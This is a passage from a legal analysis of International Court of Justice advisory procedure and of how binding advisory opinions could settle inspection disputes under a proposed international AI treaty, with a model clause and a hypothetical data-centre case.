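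The ILO did not cite the binding force of the Court's opinions among its objections. It also remained willing to use the advisory procedure in other matters. Seven years later, its Governing Body referred the question of the right to strike to the Court "for decision".

### Which problems would also affect states?

The problems with hearings and correspondence arose because one side was an individual. A government can send the Court its own written statement and speak at a hearing, as Malaysia's Solicitor General did in the case about the UN rapporteur. The organisation does not have to forward the government's arguments, and the judges can fairly let both sides speak.

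Private participants are not completely excluded. In the right-to-strike case, the ILO hoped that international employers' and workers' organisations could take part "directly and on an equal footing" with governments, and the Court invited six of them to make written submissions. Saez García would have benefited from such access, but she was an individual, not an organisation.

Some treaty clauses also give the parties unequal access to the procedure. Section 32 of the Specialized Agencies Convention and the 1988 drug trafficking convention both favour the organisation over the government in starting the procedure. Section 30 of the General Convention is more balanced, though the organ that decides belongs to the UN. The 1986 Vienna Convention comes closest to equality.

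A state could therefore use the Court's 2012 reasoning against a one-sided clause. The Court based equality partly on the good administration of justice and on its own judicial character, and those reasons apply whoever the parties are. The state could not rely on the human rights treaty, which the Court also used, because that treaty protects individuals.

The state's argument would still be weaker than an employee's. Governments negotiate treaties and can often make a reservation to a dispute clause, whereas an employee usually has to accept the employer's rules. A member state can also vote in the organisation. Article XII let one side reopen a case that a court had already decided, while a clause like Section 30 sends an undecided question to the Court. The state may therefore gain from the answer as much as the organisation. Since the judges answered IFAD's request despite their objections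 to Article XII, they would be unlikely to refuse a request merely because a state could not have made it.

IFAD's first question treated a disputed fact as settled, and a body requesting an opinion in a dispute with a government could word its question the same way. The government could at least object in its own submissions, and the Court showed in 2012 that it will not accept a question's assumptions without examining them.

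## Who may ask for an opinion, and how does the case proceed?

Article 96 of the UN Charter governs who may ask for an advisory opinion. States cannot decide this by treaty alone, even if they agree by treaty to accept the opinion. The Court follows largely the same procedure whether or not the opinion will be binding, so a state that has promised to accept it has fewer procedural rights than a defendant in a lawsuit.

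### Who has access

Only the General Assembly and the Security Council may ask about any legal question. Every other body needs the Assembly's authorisation and may ask only about legal questions that arise within its own activities. The Assembly usually authorises a body once, for all future requests. The UN General Assembly (1946) authorised the Economic and Social Council in the Court's first year, and most agencies received authorisation through their agreements with the UN. According to *Questions & Answers about the advisory procedure*, five UN organs and sixteen agencies may request opinions, but the General Assembly has requested about 60 per cent of them.

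The Secretary-General still may not request advisory opinions. A list of legal opinions that the United Nations issued in 1992 includes one on a suggestion that the General Assembly authorise him to do so.

### The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation

The IAEA is neither a UN organ nor a specialised agency, so the wording of Article 96 does not obviously cover it. In its agreement with the IAEA, the UN therefore undertook to "take the necessary action" to let the agency's General Conference or Board of Governors seek opinions. The General Assembly approved that agreement on 14 November 1957 and authorised the agency the same day (UN General Assembly, *Resolutions Adopted without Reference to a Committee*, 1957). The agency may ask about legal questions within the scope of its activities, except those about its relations with the UN or the specialised agencies.

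The authorising resolution cites Article 96 without explaining how the IAEA fits the article's terms. The Assembly evidently treated the agency as equivalent to a specialised agency. A government could still contest this if the IAEA ever invoked its privileges agreement against that government, but would be arguing against almost seventy years of acceptance.

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention wanted similar access for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which would monitor the convention. The United Nations' *U.N. Legal Opinion* (1992) advised that there should be no legal obstacle if the OPCW's relationship with the UN followed the IAEA model. It added that the General Assembly would have to decide whether to authorise the OPCW to request opinions. The convention accordingly lets the OPCW's two governing bodies request them "subject to authorization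 from the General Assembly".

The OPCW has less freedom to request opinions than the IAEA. Its agreement with the UN, concluded in 2000 and in force since 2001, gives it no general permission to ask the Court. Each request must first go to the UN General Assembly, which "will decide upon the request in accordance with Article 96" (UN General Assembly, *Cooperation between the United Nations and the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2001). The agreement does not specify whether the Assembly would then let the OPCW ask the Court or would submit the question itself. In either case, the OPCW needs two votes, one in The Hague and one in New York, and a government that loses the first can campaign against the request before the second.

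### Why the Court refused the World Health Organization

In May 1993 the World Health Organization's assembly voted to ask the Court whether, in view of the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, "including the WHO Constitution". In July 1996 the Court declined to answer.

In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice accepted that the WHO was authorised to request an opinion and had asked a legal question. The request failed because the question did not arise within the scope of the WHO's activities. The Court accepted that the functions listed in the WHO's constitution allow it to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, and even to take preventive measures. But the question was whether using the weapons was legal, and the Court thought the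 WHO's work did not depend on the answer, since doctors would face the same injuries whether or not an attack was lawful.

The judges supported this with the "principle of speciality", under which an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it and any implied powers it needs to do its job. A state, by contrast, has general powers. The judges also reasoned that the Charter divides work among the parts of the UN system, and leaves the use of force and disarmament to the UN itself. They wrote that the notion of a specialised agency would lose almost all its meaning if an agency could ask about the legality of a weapon merely because the weapon affected its objectives.

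Supporters of the request pointed out that the WHO's members had adopted it by the required majority. The judges replied that a correct vote cannot give an organisation a power it lacks. The request also referred to the WHO Constitution, but the organisation could not seek an interpretation of its constitution on matters outside its functions.

The international lawyer Dapo Akande criticised the ruling in a 1998 article for taking too narrow a view of the WHO's powers. The text of the opinion gives this criticism some support, because one of the WHO functions the judges quoted is to propose international conventions on health. An organisation considering whether to propose a ban on something harmful has a practical reason to find out whether the law already forbids it. The Court's distinction between a weapon's effects and its legality takes little account of that reason.

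Some limit is still necessary, since almost any war or industrial policy affects health. The Court could have set a less strict limit, but Article 96 plainly requires one.

The General Assembly, to which this limit does not apply, had meanwhile asked its own question about the legality of nuclear weapons. The Court heard both requests at the same sittings and answered only the Assembly's.

### What a treaty cannot grant

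The Court takes requests for advisory opinions only from bodies that the Charter authorises, either directly or through the General Assembly. Suppose thirty states create an organisation to supervise a new treaty. They agree that its council may request an advisory opinion in any dispute with a member, and that both sides will accept the opinion as decisive. Their promise to accept the opinion is valid, but if the council asked without Charter authorisation, the Court would have to refuse for lack of jurisdiction, even though all thirty states had consented.

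The founders could seek a general authorisation, as the IAEA did, or accept a separate vote on each request, as the OPCW did. They could also have a UN organ make the request, as under the 1986 Vienna Convention and the 1988 drug trafficking convention. Under each arrangement, states outside the treaty have a say in whether its dispute clause can operate. A general authorisation is the most useful because they need the Assembly's support only once, before anyone knows which government will be in dispute.

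The Court could still refuse an authorised organisation's request, as it refused the WHO's in 1996, if the question went beyond the organisation's functions. The judges looked first at the WHO's constitution, so founders can reduce this risk by stating in their organisation's constitution that it is to oversee compliance with the treaty. A question about whether a member has complied would then concern the organisation's own work. The WHO had no comparable function for the laws of war.

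### Who chooses the words?

A request needs a majority, and its sponsors draft it partly to win votes. In December 2024 the Assembly requested the opinion on Israel's obligations towards the UN by 137 votes to 12, with 22 abstentions. A 2022 request about Israeli policies in the occupied territory had passed by only 87 votes to 26, with 53 abstentions. Haris Huremagić, who gives both counts in Völkerrechtsblog's *UNRWA, Gaza and the Recent Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2025), suggested that the drafters of the later text may have avoided invoking the General Convention directly in order to gain broad support. Invoking it directly would have made the opinion clearly decisive.

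The body that votes to request an opinion also decides the wording of the question. It may adopt a different text from the one the organisation's lawyers propose, as the Secretary-General found in the Malaysian dispute. In 1952 the General Assembly recommended letting its legal committee help draft requests, but this had never happened by 1996, according to Keith's *The Advisory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, published that year.

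The Court can correct a badly drafted question. Keith thought the most spectacular example was a 1980 opinion about the WHO's regional office in Alexandria. After Egypt signed the Camp David agreements with Israel, other states in the region wanted to move the office. The WHO asked whether the section on negotiation and notice in its 1951 agreement with Egypt applied to such a move. The judges decided that the real question was which legal rules governed the move as a whole. Their answer included a duty to consult, which the WHO had not mentioned. They explained that an incomplete reply could be misleading.

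Rewriting the question protects a state from a slanted one, but a government that had promised to be bound might object that it had agreed to accept an answer to the original question, not to the judges' version. Under Section 30, the objection would probably fail unless the new question went beyond the difference between the two sides.

Open-ended questions carry a similar risk. In 1970 the Security Council asked what "legal consequences for States" followed from South Africa's continued presence in Namibia. The Court had to work out the content of its answer largely for itself. It found that South Africa had to leave and that UN members must not recognise its rule, but it made exceptions for acts such as registering births and marriages. A question like this is useful to a political body that wants guidance, but when the opinion will be binding, a narrower question gives both sides a better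 idea of what they may have to do.

### How states take part

Article 66 of the Court's Statute governs participation. The Registrar notifies every state entitled to appear before the Court, including all UN members. Within days, the Court or its President usually issues an order that names the states and organisations likely to have useful information and sets a deadline for their written statements. Others can ask to take part. The requesting body sends a dossier of relevant documents, which the Court publishes on its website.

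The Court may then allow those that filed statements to comment on one another's in a second round. It also decides whether to hold a hearing. According to the International Court of Justice's procedural guide, *Request for Advisory Opinion* (2023), a state that filed nothing in writing may still speak there. International non-governmental organisations can submit documents on their own initiative, but these do not become part of the case file. The Registry keeps them in a designated place in the Peace Palace, where governments can consult and cite them.

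This procedure suits a general question about the law, on which many governments have views. Thirty-five states filed statements on the WHO's request. It suits a dispute between an organisation and one member less well, because that member may be the only state the answer will bind, but formally it is one participant among many, with the same deadlines as governments with nothing at stake.

Article 68 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice tells the Court to follow the rules for lawsuits between states in advisory cases, as far as it considers them applicable. Under Article 102 of its Rules, the Court must consider "above all" whether the request relates to a legal question actually pending between two or more states. The case for applying the lawsuit rules is stronger the more a request resembles a lawsuit.

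### Can a state choose a judge?

In a lawsuit, a state that has no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose a temporary one, called a judge ad hoc. Article 102(3) of the Rules extends this right to advisory cases about a question pending between states. In *Western Sahara*, the Court let Morocco choose a judge because Morocco appeared to have a legal dispute with Spain over the territory.

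A dispute under Section 30 is between a state and the UN, so Article 102(3), as written, does not cover it. A government could ask for a judge ad hoc under the more general Article 68, arguing that the opinion will bind it just as a judgment would and that who happens to sit on the Court should not matter. In the 1988 case about the PLO's mission, an American judge took part although the United States was one side of the dispute, while Malaysia had no judge of its own in the 1999 case.

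The argument against letting the state choose a judge ad hoc is that such judges are meant to put two states on an equal footing. An organisation has no nationality, so the state does not face an opponent with a judge of its own nationality on the bench. If the state chose a judge, the UN might fairly ask to do the same. States that care about this would do better to settle it in the treaty or seek a change to the Rules than to rely on the judges' discretion. The treaty alone, however, could not oblige the Court to seat a judge ad hoc.

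### How the judges establish facts

The requesting body normally supplies much of the evidence as well as the question. In the Malaysian case and the 1988 case, the request referred the judges to facts set out by the Secretary-General, although he represented one side. The state can respond with its own documents, and the judges can question participants, as they did at the hearings on nuclear weapons.

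Article 68 also lets the Court use procedures from cases between states, such as hearing witnesses and obtaining expert reports. The judges may appoint assessors, specialists who sit with them but have no vote. The Court has seldom needed any of these in disputes over immunity, because the two sides have mostly disagreed about the law.

A technical dispute would be harder because the evidence may be confidential. An inspection report, for example, may contain a member's industrial or military secrets. The IAEA and the OPCW have agreed to give the Court information it requires, but under arrangements that protect confidential material. The participants' written statements are confidential at first, but the Court may publish them once the hearings open. An organisation might therefore withhold the most important evidence, and the judges might be unable to establish the facts. The Permanent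 Court declined the *Eastern Carelia* request partly because it could not do so, and missing evidence could likewise leave the parties without an opinion.

One way to reduce the problem is to have inspectors or another expert body establish the facts first, then ask the Court only what the treaty requires given those facts. The state would also have to accept the factual findings. Otherwise, it could accept the opinion in principle but deny that it applied.

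### Urgent requests

Under Article 103 of the Rules, the Court must take all necessary steps to speed up a case if the requesting body says it needs an urgent answer, or if the judges find an early answer desirable. By January 2025, requesting bodies had expressly relied on this article twice, according to Völkerrechtsblog. The Court answered the first request, made by the General Assembly in 1988, in seven weeks, but took about two and a half years to answer the second, the ILO's question on the right to strike.

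| Request | Cited Article 103? | Time to the Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration over the PLO's mission (1988) | Yes | 7 weeks |
| Romania and the UN expert (1989) | No | Under 7 months |
| Malaysia and the UN expert (1998) | No | Under 9 months |
| Israel's obligations towards the UN (2024) | No, but the Assembly asked for the "utmost urgency" | 10 months |
| IFAD's challenge to a staff judgment (2010) | No | Almost 2 years |
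| Right to strike (2023) | Yes | About 2½ years |
| The WHO and nuclear weapons (1993) | No | 2 years 10 months |

The length of a case seems to depend more on the type of question than on its label. In 1988 the Court decided one narrow point about a treaty between two parties, whereas the WHO's question concerned every state with an interest in nuclear weapons. Governments had until June 1994 to file statements, and several obtained an extension to September. They then had until June 1995 to comment on one another's statements, so the written stage alone took twenty-one months.

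The three disputes between the UN and a member over immunities each took less than a year, which is fast for an international court but can still be too slow. In the Israeli case, the Court's President cited Article 103 and set a deadline for written statements that fell only ten weeks after the Assembly's vote, but Israel's laws against UNRWA took effect a month before that deadline.

### Interim measures

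In a lawsuit, the Court can order provisional measures under Article 41 of its Statute to protect the parties' rights until it gives judgment. As of January 2025, it had never done so in an advisory case. The General Assembly mentioned Article 41 in its 1988 request, but the judges decided that this was not a formal request for measures. They did not decide whether they could order measures in an advisory case, and the question became less pressing because they answered the request quickly.

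Huremagić argued that the Court could order provisional measures in advisory proceedings when the opinion takes the place of a judgment. Some scholars think such measures would have no purpose in advisory proceedings, because there are no parties with rights to protect and no final decision to wait for. He replied that neither point holds for these opinions. Under the General Convention, the UN and the member state both have rights at stake, and they have agreed to accept the result. Since Article 68 lets the judges apply the rules for lawsuits, he argued, they could order measures even on their own initiative. He thought they were unlikely to do so in the Israeli case, since the Assembly had not clearly invoked Section 30.

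His argument about the Court's power is persuasive, but it does not settle whether a state must obey an interim order. Under Section 30 the parties promise to accept the opinion, and an interim order is not an opinion. A state could respect the final opinion and still argue that it never agreed to obey an earlier order. The parties to a new treaty could address this by promising to follow any interim measures the Court indicates, or by agreeing to suspend the disputed conduct as soon as an authorised body requests an opinion. The second promise would be more reliable because it would not depend on the judges acting, but it would also let the organisation halt a member's conduct for months just by requesting an opinion.

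## How would such a clause work in an AI treaty?

No one appears to have published a proposal for a binding-opinion clause in an AI treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention and the main draft agreements leave disputes to negotiation or to a political council. An AI treaty could adapt Section 30 in at least three ways, depending on whether the treaty creates an agency and whether that agency belongs to the UN system. In each case, the Court would decide what the treaty means, and inspectors or technical experts would have to establish the facts.

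### What AI treaties and drafts provide now

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Its parties must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 29, parties in a dispute seek a settlement through "negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which can include taking the matter to the Conference of the Parties, where their governments meet (Council of Europe, 2024). The article does not mention the International Court of Justice or advisory opinions. Two governments could take a particular dispute to the Court only if both agreed. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and it had none by August 2026, according to Magliveras (2026).

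The most detailed draft comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. MIRI believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and keeping more computing power than that of sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities.

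Under Article XI of that draft, a state that suspects another of a violation notifies it and the coalition's Executive Council. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not resolve the matter, the state that raised the concern can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include cyber operations and military strikes.

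Article XI does not mention the Court either. The commentary on it mentions the Court once, in a passage about the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model. Parties to that convention are "encouraged to refer cases to the International Court of Justice as appropriate". The MIRI team left this provision out of its own article, along with the chemical weapons organisation's power to seek advisory opinions with the General Assembly's authorisation.

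Speed was probably one reason, since the team wanted rulings quickly enough for states to wait for them before taking Protective Actions. The team may also not have considered the advisory procedure. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law".

A binding opinion could fill a gap in the MIRI draft. The Executive Council's first members would be the United States and China, and inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. A smaller state that thought the Council had misread the agreement could not take the question to a court.

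*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, has a much shorter dispute clause. States would consult one another and settle disputes by negotiation or "other peaceful means of the parties' choice", in accordance with Article 33 of the UN Charter. Article 33 lists judicial settlement among those means but does not require states to choose it. The clause does not mention the Court or advisory opinions, and it covers only disputes between states, because the treaty would commit its parties to negotiate the creation of an agency but would not create one. The parties could still disagree about many things. For example, each state must report "large concentrations of advanced hardware", but Miotti did not define "large".

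Other writers want stronger dispute settlement but do not propose using the Court. Jianyun Huang argues for a treaty-based AI organisation in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) and expects it to provide "mechanisms for dispute resolution", but does not name any. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its binding dispute settlement as a model.

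### Three ways to reach the Court

| Design | Who asks the Court | Who can block the request | Who must accept the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inside the UN system | The agency's council | Enough council members to defeat the vote | The agency and the state |
| Independent agency | The General Assembly, on the agency's proposal | Enough members of the agency's council or of the General Assembly | The agency and the state |
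| Dispute between states | A UN organ or authorised agency, at one state's request | Enough members of that body, or possibly one permanent member in the Security Council | Both states |

In all three, the Court can also decline to answer.

### An agency inside the UN system

In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it too late to ask for a pause in AI development but wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. Such a convention could create a specialised agency, which the General Assembly could authorise, in a single decision, to request advisory opinions. But a framework convention may create only a regular conference of its parties and a small secretariat, and neither could ask the Court for an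 opinion without authorisation.

Once the agency had its authorisation, states outside the treaty would have no further vote. If the agency and a member disagreed about the treaty, the agency's council would decide whether to ask the Court for an opinion. If the council worked by consensus, a member in dispute with the agency could block the request alone, provided it had a council seat. Under a simple majority, it would need allies to block the request.

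A rule like the WTO's would make it even harder to block a request. When a WTO member asks for a panel to hear its complaint, the WTO must set one up unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees not to. The AI agency's council could similarly treat a request for an advisory opinion as approved unless two-thirds of its members voted against it. The International Court of Justice would probably accept such a request if the treaty clearly set out this voting rule, but this is untested.

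The opinion would bind the agency as well as the state. If the Court rejected the agency's reading of the treaty, the agency would have to withdraw any demand based on that reading. The opinion would not bind other members, but the agency could hardly apply one reading to the state that had gone to the Court and another to everyone else.

The treaty should also say that the agency's functions include interpreting and applying the treaty's inspection rules. Otherwise, the Court could refuse the agency's request for an opinion, as it refused the World Health Organization's.

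### An independent agency

States can also create an AI organisation outside the UN system. Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation. Iran, Vietnam and several others signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

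WAICO's functions, as Magliveras describes them, include training, technical cooperation and coordinating members' rules and standards, all for civilian AI. It is not an inspectorate, but its structure shows how an independent agency might handle a request for an advisory opinion. WAICO's council decides by consensus or, if every effort at consensus fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. If all 29 original signatories joined and only the minimum of twenty attended and voted, seven could block a proposal to seek an opinion.

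An independent agency would then need a second vote, in the General Assembly. No state has a veto there, but governments that never joined the treaty can vote, and they may have their own reasons to help or obstruct the agency. The Assembly can also change the question. The promise to accept the opinion should therefore cover any question the Assembly asks on the agency's proposal, so that a state can't reject the opinion because a few words were altered. The promise should still be limited to questions involved in the original disagreement, because otherwise states would be agreeing to accept an answer to almost anything.

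The treaty should also specify the status of any advisory opinion about it that the General Assembly requests on its own initiative. The simplest rule is to treat such an opinion as ordinary, non-binding advice. This would avoid the uncertainty about Section 30 that followed the Assembly's request concerning Israel.

The legal advantage of going through the General Assembly is that it may ask any legal question, so the limits of the agency's own functions matter less. The main disadvantage is delay. A treaty among some states cannot set a deadline for the Assembly, so the treaty needs an alternative, such as arbitration, in case the Assembly does not act in time.

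The agency and the state would have to accept the opinion even though the Court would address it to the Assembly. The UN would have no obligations to either of them under the treaty.

### Disputes between states

One government might accuse another of training a model above the treaty's limit. A compromissory clause, the usual solution, would let the first government sue the second. If states refused to accept lawsuits, the treaty could instead let either government ask an authorised body to request an advisory opinion, which both would promise to treat as binding.

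The 1986 Vienna Convention and the 1988 drug trafficking convention make advisory opinions binding only in disputes that involve an international organisation. An AI treaty would extend this to disputes that the Court could also decide by judgment.

By joining the treaty, both states would have consented to settling a dispute between them through a binding advisory opinion, even though the process can look like a lawsuit. The Court would still have to make sure that the procedure was fair. This would be easier than in a dispute with an agency, because the Court's rules on judges ad hoc already cover questions pending between states.

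Unlike in a lawsuit, the complaining state must first win a vote to request an opinion. If the treaty relied on the Security Council to make the request, the United States or China might veto any case it disliked. Going through the General Assembly or a specialised agency would avoid the veto, though an agency could ask only about matters within its own work. The treaty could name more than one body, so that a state refused by one could try another.

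This design would also suit the European Union, which cannot be a party to a lawsuit at the Court. The EU helped negotiate the AI convention, as the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) records, and it may join. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) are part of a proposal to do so. If an AI treaty had only a compromissory clause, the EU could neither bring a case under it nor face one. A clause on advisory opinions could cover both situations, as long as it allowed either side to start the procedure, which the 1988 convention does not.

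### A model clause

The following text is an illustration, not a quotation from any treaty or proposal. It is for an agency in the UN system that the General Assembly has already authorised to request opinions.

> 1. If the Agency and a Party differ over the interpretation or application of this Treaty and do not settle the difference within 30 days, either may require the Council to request an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice on any legal question involved.
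> 2. The Council shall make the request within 14 days, on facts that both sides accept or that the Expert Panel has found.
> 3. The Agency and the Party shall accept the opinion as decisive and carry it out within 30 days.
> 4. While the difference lasts, the Party shall preserve the equipment and records concerned and follow any interim measures that the Expert Panel orders.
> 5. If the Council does not make the request in time, or the Court declines to answer, either side may take the difference to arbitration under Annex B.

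The phrases do the following work:

- **"Differ over the interpretation or application"** comes from Section 30, so the Court's earlier rulings would help to interpret it. A state that simply locked the gate and gave no reason would still have a difference with the agency.
- **"Within 30 days"** gives both sides time to negotiate but prevents either from negotiating indefinitely. Section 30 has no such limit.
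- **"Either may require the Council"** gives the state the same right as the agency to start the procedure, which governments lack under the Specialized Agencies Convention.
- **"Any legal question involved"** keeps the request to points on which the two sides actually disagree.
- **"Shall make the request within 14 days"** puts the council under a duty, though nobody can force its members to vote for the request. The treaty could add the WTO's voting rule for this purpose.
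- **"On facts that both sides accept or that the Expert Panel has found"** stops the agency from writing its own version of a disputed fact into the question. It also prevents the state from accepting the opinion and then denying that the facts fit it.
- **"Accept the opinion as decisive"** is the promise that makes the opinion binding. Section 30 leaves open what a state must then do and by when, so the model clause adds "carry it out within 30 days".
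- **"Preserve the equipment and records"** protects the evidence. The duty to follow interim measures comes from the treaty itself, so it does not depend on whether the Court can order such measures in an advisory case.
- **"Arbitration under Annex B"** provides a substitute if there is no opinion. The annex would have to name someone to appoint an arbitrator for a side that refused to choose one. Otherwise the state could stop the arbitration as the United States did in 1988.

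If the agency were independent, the council would propose the request to the General Assembly, and the deadline would need to be longer. A clause for disputes between states would use "two Parties" instead of "the Agency and a Party" and would name the bodies those states could approach.

### An inspector at the data centre

A hypothetical treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Its agency may inspect any "covered cluster", which the treaty defines as a group of AI chips "operated together" with more computing power than sixteen H100s. The two numbers come from the MIRI draft, but the definition is invented for this example.

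A data centre has ten rooms. A different company rents each room and keeps fifteen H100s in it, and a fast network links all the rooms. The agency finds out about the site from sales records and electricity use, and demands access. The state refuses because, it says, the building contains ten separate groups of chips, each too small to meet the definition. The agency says there is a single group of 150.

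The two sides agree on how many chips there are and that the network exists, but they disagree about whether "operated together" covers chips that *could* work on the same task or only chips that do. The Court could answer that question of treaty interpretation without knowing much about computers.

Under the model clause, the case might go like this:

1. The agency and the state negotiate for 30 days. In the meantime, the expert panel finds that the network is fast enough to train one model on all 150 chips.
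2. The agency requires its council to go to the Court, and within 14 days the council sends a question. It asks whether "operated together" covers chips that a shared network allows their owners to use for a single training run, even if they have never done so.
3. The state and the agency send the Court written statements and speak at a hearing. Other governments may take part, since the answer will affect their data centres too.
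4. About nine months after the request, the Court answers yes. It reasons that the treaty is meant to prevent large training runs, and that inspectors could not do this if they had to prove a run had taken place before they could enter.
5. The state has 30 days to let the inspectors in.

If the Court had answered no, the agency would have had to withdraw its demand. It could have made a new one only with evidence that the companies had used their chips together.

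Inspectors still have to determine from the machines and their records whether anyone broke the limit on training, because the opinion does not settle that question. If they find a prohibited training run, the state can challenge their measurements, but it can no longer argue that the treaty doesn't cover the building.

The opinion also does not bind the ten companies. If one of them asked a local court to keep the inspectors out, the state would have the same difficulty as Malaysia, whose government had to give effect to an immunity in lawsuits between private parties. The treaty should therefore require each member to pass a law in advance that gives inspectors a right of entry.

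### Facts that nobody can see from outside

The example is easy in one respect, because the state admits that the network exists. If it denied this, inspectors might have to enter the site to find out whether it was a covered cluster, but they could enter only if it was.

A conditional question avoids part of the problem. The council could ask what the definition would cover if the rooms shared a network, since the Court has accepted since 1948 that it may answer abstract legal questions. The opinion would settle the law, but the state could still deny the facts. To settle the facts too, the treaty could give the expert panel a limited right to visit any suspected site, whether or not the treaty covered it. The panel would inspect only what it needed to classify the site, such as the number of chips, the cables between rooms and the power supply.

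The panel's membership would then matter as much as the Court's. In the MIRI draft, both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors. This is fair, but a state could block an inspection by rejecting every candidate. Scher and colleagues partly address this risk by having the coalition's technical body work with states to keep lists of approved inspectors. A treaty could also let the agency choose from the list if the two states did not agree within a day or two.

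Some definitions mix law with technical judgment. If the treaty covered only chips on a "high-speed" network, the judges would have to decide what speed qualified, and they would probably defer to experts. Drafters could avoid this by specifying a minimum speed in a technical annex, so that the panel would only have to measure the network and the Court would only have to interpret the text.

### What the companies and the state want to hide

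A data centre may contain trade secrets, customers' data and models, which can be worth far more than the hardware. The Court may publish the written statements and the requesting body's documents, so neither side should put sensitive material in them. In the example, neither has to, because the judges need to know that 150 chips share a network of a certain speed, but not which companies rent the rooms or what they train there. Before the council sent the request, the panel could show the state its summary of the facts and remove details the Court did not need.

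The state may worry more about the inspectors than about the Court. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Any other state that let inspectors in would have to assume that both governments could see their report. This gives it a reason to contest coverage even when its legal argument is weak.

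Military sites would be harder to deal with. The Council of Europe's convention does not cover national defence, and its parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. If an AI treaty had similar exceptions, a state could claim that the ten rooms belonged to its defence ministry. The Court could interpret "national defence", but a state could hardly prove that a secret project qualified without revealing something about it. The treaty could let a small group of inspectors with security clearance check the claim and report only whether it was true. If the treaty let each state decide what counted as defence, the Court would have little to interpret.

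### Nine months is a long time in AI

The agency in the example waits about nine months for the Court's answer, roughly as long as the UN waited in the Malaysian case. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training. At half that speed, 150 of them would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about five months. The companies could therefore finish a prohibited run, copy the model elsewhere and delete the records well before the Court answered.

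But the interim measures can be mild. The panel could order the state to have the rooms disconnected from one another, and check this by inspecting the network equipment, which holds no models. Each company could keep using its fifteen chips, which would take more than four years to reach the limit. The measure would cause the companies little disruption if the state later won, and would prevent the harm the agency feared if the state lost.

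Not every site would allow such a neat solution. If one company had 150 chips in a single room, the panel might have to stop it from training models there, leaving it able only to run existing models on them for months. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, and at that price the chips would be worth roughly $4.7 million. The treaty might promise compensation if the agency lost, which would also discourage the agency from making weak demands.

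Another option would be to let the inspectors in at once and decide later whether they had a right to enter. The MIRI draft comes close to this by requiring a state to grant access within 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection. Immediate entry is safer if a dangerous training run may already be under way, but the inspectors would still know what they had seen even if a later opinion favoured the state. A reasonable compromise would be to disconnect or seal equipment in ordinary cases and to require immediate entry only when the panel found credible evidence of a prohibited run.

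Even with good interim measures, the Court could not replace an emergency procedure. A government that feared an imminent catastrophe would not wait nine months, or even the seven weeks the Court took for its fastest answer to an urgent request. The agency would have to make a provisional decision within days, and the Court's opinion would later settle whether the agency had read the treaty correctly. The agency could then apply the Court's reading at the next data centre without another nine-month case.

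### Should the agency change the definition instead?

An AI agency may be able to win a dispute over a definition more quickly by rewriting the definition. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can change specific definitions, subject to the Executive Council's veto. In the example, that body could replace "operated together" with "connected by a network", and the ten rooms would fall within the treaty from then on.

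This method is better for technical thresholds. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls as algorithms improve, so the agency will have to revise its numbers anyway, and a court should not choose them. An advisory opinion on a definition also loses much of its value once the definition changes.

But a state is unlikely to keep trusting an agency that can redefine its own powers whenever the state resists them. The state joined under the old wording, and it may fairly ask whether that wording already required it to open the building. A new definition also would not settle whether the state broke the treaty by refusing access before the change. The agency could therefore keep the power to adjust numbers in a technical annex, while only the parties could change the words that determine which sites it may enter. Those words would then last long enough for an advisory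 opinion about them to be useful.

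## Would states that avoid the Court accept such a clause?

A government that refuses to face lawsuits at the International Court of Justice would probably also refuse a clause making the Court's advisory opinions binding, even though the procedure has a different name. Thirteen states, including China and Russia, have excluded or limited Section 30 of the General Convention, and ten of them expressly rejected the duty to accept an opinion as decisive. The United States and India made no such reservation when they joined in 1970 and 1948 respectively, but a treaty on AI would constrain them much more than the General Convention, which covers the UN's immunities.

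### What the clause changes for a state

In a technical sense, a binding-opinion clause does produce binding rulings without contentious jurisdiction, and it lets an international organisation argue its own side.

For the government concerned, however, such a clause is much like a compromissory clause. Under either clause, the government consents when it joins the treaty, cannot stop a later case by withholding consent, and must follow the result. The main difference is that a UN organ or agency must first vote to request an advisory opinion.

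If governments objected mainly to lawsuits, we would expect some of their reservations to exclude lawsuits under Section 30 but keep the advisory procedure.

### Which states have excluded Section 30?

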